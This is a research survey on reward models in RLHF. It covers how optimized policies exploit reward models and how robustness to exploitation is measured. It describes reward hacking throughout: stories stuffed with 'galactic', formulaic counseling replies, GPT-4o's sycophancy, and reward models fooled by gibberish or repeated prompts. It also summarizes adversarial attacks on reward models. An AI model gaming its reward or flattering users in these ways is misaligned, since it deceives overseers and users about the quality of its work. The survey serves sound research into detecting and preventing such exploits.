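# Training reward models to resist exploitation by the policies optimized against them

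## Reward models and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how highly people would rate the response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments, it gives some bad responses high scores, and a policy trained on its scores tends to drift towards those responses. This is usually called reward hacking or overoptimization. One family of remedies changes how developers train the reward model, rather than the policy, so that such responses become rarer or harder to find.

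### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on high-quality example answers to get the starting policy. They then collect comparisons between responses, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy by reinforcement learning on its scores. They use comparisons because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer for an annotator to write down, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

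In one example the survey takes from PRISM, a public dataset, a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and training sets typically hold tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs.

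To build the reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that produces a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

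and the loss for a pair in which the annotator chose A is −log P(A over B). Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, the implied probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the scores been the other way round, the probability of the annotator's choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. A pair's effect on the scores depends on one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case above, 0.73 in the second, and less than 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. A pair therefore has almost no effect if the model already favors the annotator's choice by a wide gap. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The loss also covers only the responses in the data. The network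 has to extrapolate scores for responses unlike those, and most exploitation starts with such responses.

### How the policy raises its score

In reinforcement learning, developers do not usually maximize the score alone. They maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: take each response that π writes, compute the logarithm of how much likelier it is under π than under π₀, and average. The unit is the nat. Liu and colleagues give the reason for this KL penalty, which is that a policy free to move anywhere may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

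*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the exact solution to the objective. The best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.5, scoring one point above another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The formula doesn't include quality, so a good response and a bad one with the same score get the same boost. The penalty protects against the bad response only to the extent that the starting policy rarely wrote it.

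In practice, training algorithms approximate this solution. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Best-of-n selection is simpler and doesn't require training the policy. The developer samples n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

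### Overoptimization under controlled conditions

Measuring reward hacking requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout training, and collecting enough human judgments for this is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

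The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. One prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives some idea of what happens as n grows.

| n | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A claim that things full of holes serve for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
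| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but further searching replaced it with a wrong one. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The design also has a weakness, because it treats the gold reward model's scores as correct even though that model makes errors too. In the last row, for example, it scores the pothole above the sponge.

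Gao and colleagues found formulas for the averaged curves. In these formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or choosing the best of roughly 150 samples. By d = 4 the gain would be zero. The group chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

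The two constants matter because they point to different causes. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random error, picking the highest proxy score would partly select for error. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, and half as fast if the error varied as much as true quality does. Under the paper's assumptions about the error, though, the gold score would never fall. The paper attributes the fall mainly to responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. By the paper's account, this second effect explains most of b, which shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. A training method that makes a reward model harder to exploit should therefore produce a smaller b and a later, higher peak in the gold score.

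In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. They also doubted that the curves would hold for policies able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their GPT-3 policies could not do.

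Later papers have reused the design with larger models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The formula described GPT-4's quality judgments of the resulting policies with half the error of a quadratic curve.

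Aouad and colleagues gave a formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded how high the gold score got before it began to fall. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 with five hundred times more data. Their theory predicts this pattern, but it assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about which responses are good. Choosing pairs because the current reward model misjudges them violates that assumption. The result therefore suggests that more ordinary data would help little, but it is still unclear how much a smaller number of well-chosen pairs could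 help.

### What exploits look like

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model from the Qwen3.5 family to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. Training also changed the reasoning the model wrote before each story, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while the score on an outside creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

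The same group trained a counseling model on a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies got longer, and many ended with a question offering two options. When one client mentioned meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream, the trained model asked what she had been like "on that first date", and then whether he would rather talk about something else. The model's score on a counseling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Language models graded both benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution, but the group repeated the counseling grading with two other judges and saw the same decline.

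Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, and a person comparing two replies might reasonably prefer the one that opens that way. The harm comes from repeating it across many replies, which isn't visible in a single preference pair.

Other exploits always produce obviously bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find responses that three highly ranked reward models score too highly. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model gave surprisingly high scores to text without punctuation. Held-out preference accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, does little to reveal these flaws.

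Reward signals have also produced unwanted behavior in released products. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic," according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

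A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors to a reward meant to encourage its "Nerdy" personality. Responses with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored outputs with creature words above other outputs for the same task. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI did not specify what kind of model computed the reward, so the case may not involve a preference reward model in the strict sense.

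### Where training the reward model comes in

To limit exploitation, developers can raise β, stop the policy's training early, or subtract a penalty from the reward when several reward models disagree about a response. Baldo and colleagues have a language model read the policy's output during training and write penalties for the exploits it spots. All of these methods leave the reward model unchanged and instead change the reward the policy trains on or how far it is optimized.

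Training a reward model to resist exploitation means changing the function r itself, which depends on the pairs in the training data, the loss that fits scores to those pairs, and the architecture of the network. A method of this kind changes at least one of the three and leaves the policy's optimizer unchanged. If the experimenter also holds β and the length of training fixed, any difference in the policy's behavior comes from the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues changed the data by adding about 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response exploited the current reward model, then trained a new one from scratch with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Baldo and colleagues tried the same type of repair on their counseling reward model, and the policy then exploited the new model in mostly different ways.

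## Why preference accuracy does not reveal exploitability

Developers usually judge a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. This measures how well the model handles typical responses, but the policy's training depends on how well it handles the responses it scores highest. A reward model can be good at the first and still be bad at the second. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark where guessing would score about 25. Two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored between 75 and 76, among the leaders. Yet Bukharin and colleagues' policy exploited a Skywork model of the same size by repeating the prompt.

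### An average and a search

The general argument has three steps.

1. Preference accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, so errors on a rare kind of response barely change it.
2. Optimization searches for the responses with the highest scores and makes the policy produce more of them.
3. If a rare response is bad and has the highest score, optimization will tend to find it, and that one error can matter more than all the pairs the model ranks correctly.

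Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the policy's responses is an exploit, and the reward model scores exploits above everything else. The chance that a random pair of responses includes an exploit is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%, so even if the reward model gets every such pair wrong, it loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The original RewardBench, a widely used test set, has 2,733 distinct prompts. With one random pair per prompt, a set of that size would contain five or six pairs with an exploit. Chance alone would move a measured accuracy of 75% by about 0.8 points in either direction, so the loss would be too small to notice.

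If 0.1% of a policy's responses are exploits that the reward model scores above all the others, best-of-n selection picks an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For the same reward model, with the same preference accuracy, this probability is 1.6% at n = 16, 63% at n = 1,000, and 99% at n = 5,000.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the exploit's share of the policy's output also depends on how far its score lies above the others. The best policy weights each response's initial probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the penalty coefficient. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1% of the output and scores 3 points above all other responses, which have equal scores. Its share grows to 29% with β = 0.5 and to 99% with β = 0.25. Preference accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score gap either, because it records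 only which response scored higher.

Accuracy can also make a reward model look worse than it is. A model that ranks responses of nearly equal quality at random will get many pairs wrong, but choosing the slightly worse response in such a pair loses almost no quality.

Some exploits may not appear in the test. Liu and colleagues point out that the optimized policy may write responses that are absent from the preference data, and therefore also absent from held-out pairs taken from the same data.

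### How rare an error can be and still matter

The third step of the argument assumes that optimization reaches the exploit, which is not always true. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preference for a response grows at a rate equal to

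probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

A response that the policy almost never writes therefore has almost no influence on training, however wrong its score. The same formula implies that a bad response usually doesn't spread if it scores below the policy's average, even when the reward model ranks it above something better. The dangerous errors are those that give above-average scores to bad responses the starting policy sometimes writes.

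Shang and colleagues proved that reward model errors on sufficiently improbable responses leave the trained policy nearly unchanged. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the theorem guarantees little for long runs. It also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. In practice, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses is probably not rare enough to ignore, since a training run that samples 100,000 responses would produce it about 100 times.

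An average can also hide an error that isn't rare. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores attempts from camera images. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Most other attempts made little progress. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The other failures were easier to tell from successes and made up about 83% of all failures, so they largely determined the overall figure.

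Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of the task raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training. These are robot policies and image-based rewards, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to chatbots, though the arithmetic of the average would be the same.

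### How well accuracy predicted the optimized policy in 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They optimized a policy against every proxy, using best-of-1,280 sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They graded each proxy by dividing the gold-score gain from optimizing it by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

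Accuracy and this grade had a Spearman rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues called the relationship weak, which is harsh for correlations of that size. Their stronger point is that proxy reward models of similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality.

The correlation also depended on how accuracy was measured. Under best-of-n, the result on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on math prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompts. Under PPO, the correlation weakened as more of the test prompts were reworded. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two strengthened the correlation slightly.

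The most informative test pairs for best-of-n set a middling response against a poor one, while those for PPO set a good response against a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggested that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so its responses end up higher in the gold ranking and the reward model's ability to order good responses matters more. This fits the argument about selection, because the most informative pairs resembled the responses that optimization would produce. In a separate test with PPO, accuracy predicted the result better when a KL penalty kept the policy closer to where it started. The correlation rose from 0.48 without the penalty to 0.67 with β = 0.05, then fell slightly to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

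#### Regressional Goodhart effects

Wen and colleagues explained the link between accuracy and overoptimization with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. The simplest mechanism is the regressional Goodhart effect. As in Gao and colleagues' analysis of random error, the proxy score r is the gold score r* plus independent noise z, so selecting for r selects partly for noise. Wen and colleagues assumed that gold scores and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_r² and σ². A response with proxy score c then has an expected gold score of d × c, where

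d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

The same two variances determine the accuracy a on random pairs. Wen and colleagues computed the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

d = sin²(π(a − ½))

At 60% accuracy, d ≈ 0.10, so only about a tenth of a high proxy score would reflect real quality. That share would rise to 0.50 at 75% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%.

Wen and colleagues concluded that independent noise was probably not the only Goodhart effect in their experiments. If it were, accuracy would be all a developer needed, because two reward models with the same accuracy would lose the same share of their score to noise, and more optimization would never make the gold score fall. The gold score barely dropped under stronger best-of-n selection when the gold reward was the model trained on unreversed labels. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels reversed, the gold score clearly declined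 for almost every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The one-in-1,000 exploit is an example of these other effects, since its error is large and, unlike independent noise, always falls on the same type of response.

The study probably makes accuracy look more informative than it is. Randomly reversed labels produce errors that closely resemble independent noise, whereas real reward models tend to share systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among reward models of different sizes.

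### RewardBench 2 and the gap between best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly to predict such results better. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including math, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The researchers ran best-of-16 on the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with 113 reward models and scored the selected responses on seven standard tests. The average RewardBench 2 score and the average test result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

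They also trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tests they used for this comparison.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different model family or different prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

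Malik and colleagues did not give a correlation for PPO, but the scores they list yield a Pearson correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and policy improvement across all 17 reward models. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is about −0.72, so the higher-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies. The model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 improved the policy by only 0.4 points. For best-of-16, the correlation is 0.91 across all 17 models and 0.65 without the three bad ones.

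The negative figure may not generalize, because it comes from only 14 models and depends on the five whose model family or training prompts did not match the policy's. Among the nine that did match, the benchmark score made almost no difference. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch, and they did not check whether the policies had found exploits. They also reported each policy's best checkpoint, which would hide a decline late in training. The experiment is therefore evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts PPO results poorly, but much weaker evidence about why.

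The strong best-of-16 result is consistent with the worked example, in which 16 samples include an exploit only 1.6% of the time. With so little search, the result depends mostly on the reward model's ordinary ranking ability.

Other groups have found similarly weak links between preference accuracy and policy quality after reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model to simulate true quality. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tested a version of accuracy that ignores an error when the worse responses all score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation did not exceed 0.4 either.

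*R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The models compared all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would make almost any correlation look weak.

### What accuracy still tells developers

Accuracy still matters. The three models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences had the lowest benchmark scores, and one of them left the policy 16 points below its starting level. Malik and colleagues call a good accuracy score necessary but not sufficient for strong results.

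Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make a similar case. They note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, and they prove that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-n. Perfect accuracy here means ranking every possible response correctly, which leaves no room for exploits. No test on a finite sample of pairs can establish that. (Even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach a policy very slowly by reinforcement learning if its scores barely differ, but that is a separate problem.)

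Accuracy is more informative when the test pairs come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy on that dataset, 76%, and the lowest on the policy's own responses, 59%. The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63% on UltraFeedback and 66% on the policy's responses. Ranking these two by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would have put them in the wrong order for training this policy. They found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

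Accuracy on the policy's responses does not reliably predict the quality gain by itself. Across all the reward models in that experiment, its Spearman correlation with the gain after one pass through the training prompts was 0.20, compared with −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The set included a perfectly accurate model that Razin and colleagues had altered so that its scores barely differed between responses, which lowered both correlations.

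Wen and colleagues got a more mixed result when they drew test pairs from the policy they were optimizing. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The studies' different designs may explain some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues randomly reversed labels, which probably damages a reward model about equally on responses from any model, while Razin and colleagues varied whether the reward model's training data included any of the policy's responses.

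How well accuracy predicts training results can also depend on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested how well two benchmarks predicted the results of GRPO training with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

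Luo and colleagues looked beyond accuracy and used the starting policy's own attempts to predict a specific exploit. They sorted the attempts by outcome and compared each outcome's average score with the scores of the attempts it could replace. Before training on a block-stacking task with three arrangements, they predicted that the policy would exploit Robometer in only one. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two.

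The prediction was possible because the robot already made the mistake often and the researchers knew which mistake to look for. For an exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses, drawing test pairs from the policy removes the mismatch between the benchmark and the policy's responses, but accuracy is still averaged over all the pairs. A set of 2,733 random pairs of the policy's own responses would contain only five or six with the exploit. Finding it means searching for high-scoring responses and checking whether they are good.

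## How robustness to exploitation is measured

Researchers measure a reward model's resistance to exploitation in four main ways. They test it on pairs of responses built to expose a known weakness. They let an attacker search for bad responses that it scores highly. They train a policy on its scores and track the policy's true quality. They estimate, before any training, which exploit a policy will find first.

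Scoring a few thousand fixed pairs is quick, whereas one policy training run with an 8-billion-parameter model took Bukharin and colleagues about 192 GPU hours. They still considered timing the onset of reward hacking in such a run the only reliable measure of robustness available before their work.

### Pairs that target a known weakness

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Nine of the changes are templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Ten imitate noise from ordinary use, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, math or safety prompts. The score is the drop in preference accuracy after each change.

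The tests covered seven highly ranked reward models and three language models that pick the better of two responses. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model changed as follows. The starting figures differ because each change applies to a different part of RewardBench.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92% | 90% |
| Delete one word | 91% | 89% |
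| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats in math pairs | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to each line of the correct code and "good" to each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |

In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore get many of these pairs right by relying on the format, and a policy could exploit that. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the correct solutions scored lower and the wrong ones scored higher.

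Other drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. A policy has no obvious reason to write in look-alike characters, and a fall towards 50% may only mean that the text has become harder for the network to process. A fall well below 50% is more informative because it means the model consistently scores the worse response higher. Paraphrasing by a language model can also change the meaning slightly, and Wu and colleagues checked for this only on a small scale. They also found that some changes barely affected the ranking but moved the scores a lot. Accuracy doesn't measure these shifts, even though a policy trains on the scores.

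The changes also altered the ranking of the seven reward models. The model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, uses it to compare ordinary reward models with two kinds trained for robustness.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can tell a subtle error from a difference in style. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

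The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 441 for safety and 529 for math. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and human annotators checked both. For code and math, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong answer, which they verified with unit tests or known solutions. Each safety pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, or a useful answer with an unnecessary refusal.

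GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which both responses have the same style, easy accuracy on the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy on the three in which the wrong response does. In the hard chat comparisons, a correct answer of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) can be paired with a wrong answer of nearly 500.

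Among the nearly 40 models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, a leading Skywork model scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.5% across all three difficulty levels. Newer models do better on the hard comparisons. In a 2026 evaluation that counted every pair equally, an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 54.7% and a newer one with 3 billion parameters scored 69.4%. Safety pairs raise both figures, and on the hard chat pairs alone the two models scored 33% and 55%.

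Liu, Yao and colleagues added the style comparisons because critics had found that reinforcement learning tends to make policies favor style over substance. A reward model that prefers wrong answers when they are long and formatted would push a policy in that direction. They also reported that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with how well policies perform after PPO training.

The 2026 figures come from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a benchmark called RewardHackBench. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one containing a single planted flaw. For 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good responses. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good response to introduce the flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked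 responses are on average 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain much. The remaining 419 pairs come from a difficult part of RewardBench.

Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Accuracy differed widely between the 13 types of flaw. One type, hedge stripping, removes the caveats that a careful answer would include. GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, preferred the good response in only 15 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs (21.4%). The sampling error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain this result. The same model was right in all 70 pairs for one of the reasoning flaws. A policy trained on GRM's scores would probably learn to drop caveats, though Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train one to test this.

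Fixed pairs of responses show whether a reward model has a particular weakness and make it easy to compare many models. But they cover only the flaws the benchmark's designers thought of, and they don't show whether a policy would ever write such responses.

### Attack success rate

An attacker can look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. For each prompt, the attacker tries to produce a response that the target reward model ranks above a better one, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Bukharin and colleagues used two definitions. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it yields two responses y₁ and y₂ such that

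r(y₁) > r(y₂) and gold(y₁) < gold(y₂)

where r is the target's score and gold is the gold reward. The weakness of this criterion is that any imperfect reward model will sometimes misorder two responses of nearly equal quality, so an attack can succeed by luck. For experiments with a gold reward model they therefore added a strict criterion:

z_r(y₁) > 0 and z_gold(y₁) < −1.96

A z-score is how many standard deviations a response's score is above the average for the starting policy's responses. The bad response must therefore score above that average on the target and far below it on the gold reward. Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as the bottom 5% of gold scores, but it is the bottom 2.5% if the scores follow a normal distribution.

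Measured attack success depends heavily on the criterion. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of 128 test prompts under the standard criterion and on none under the strict one. For a policy deliberately trained for three times the optimal duration, the rates were 7.6% and 1.3%. That policy often wrote good responses with small quirks such as excessive formatting. The strict criterion examines one response at a time, so it is poorly suited to exploits whose harm comes from repetition, such as opening every reply with "Okay".

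The attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker searches. Rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose never succeeded against the same reward model under either criterion. This mostly reflects a weak attack, because Bukharin and colleagues' own adversary, a policy trained to find exploits, succeeded on every test prompt under both criteria.

The number of attempts per prompt matters as well. If each attempt independently works 2% of the time, at least one will work on 8% of prompts with four attempts and on 64% with 50. The reported success rate also depends on how the attacker chooses which attempt to submit. When Bukharin and colleagues removed a filter that kept only the responses on which two reward models strongly disagreed, their strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 73%. Their comparison with TextFooler favored TextFooler,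 which had at least 50 attempts per test prompt while their adversary had four.

Real reward models usually have no gold model to compare against, so a human or another language model has to judge which response is better. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model, the success rate was 83% as judged by human annotators, 71% by the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% by Llama 405B. TextFooler's success rates against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, as assessed by the same judges, were 20%, 56% and 2% respectively.

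Some of the disagreement comes from how the language models' preferences were counted. The models compared each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times, so inconsistent judgments lower the rate. Bukharin and colleagues warned that the attacks might fool the language models too. Four annotators rated only 50 samples per method, which gives the human figures a standard error of about 5 points, far too small to explain the gap between 83% and 24%.

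A high attack success rate, confirmed by people, is strong evidence that a reward model has exploitable errors. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find them, because an adversary trained to make two reward models disagree searches much harder for errors than a policy trained only to score well. A low rate shows only that one attacker rarely succeeded with the budget it had.

### Training a policy and tracking its true quality

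Training a policy on the reward model's scores directly tests for exploitation. The experimenter tracks gold reward during training and can report its peak, the step at which it starts to fall, or its final value. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because the peak doesn't show whether gold reward later collapsed.

Gao and colleagues' design works only when the gold reward model has labeled the training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a method that works with human labels. They split their human comparisons in two and trained a separate reward model on each part, which they called the train and test preference models. They trained the policy on the train model's scores and used the test model only to grade the policy's responses. If the train model's score keeps rising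 while the test model's falls behind, the policy is exploiting errors that the two models do not share.

One study found that reward models became less robust at high scores and that larger reward models were more robust. The researchers attributed the loss of robustness at high scores to a lack of data on high-scoring responses, so they collected new comparisons of responses from the trained policies and retrained the reward model on them. The retrained model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original data but only 67% accurate on comparisons from the trained policies, because better responses are harder to tell apart.

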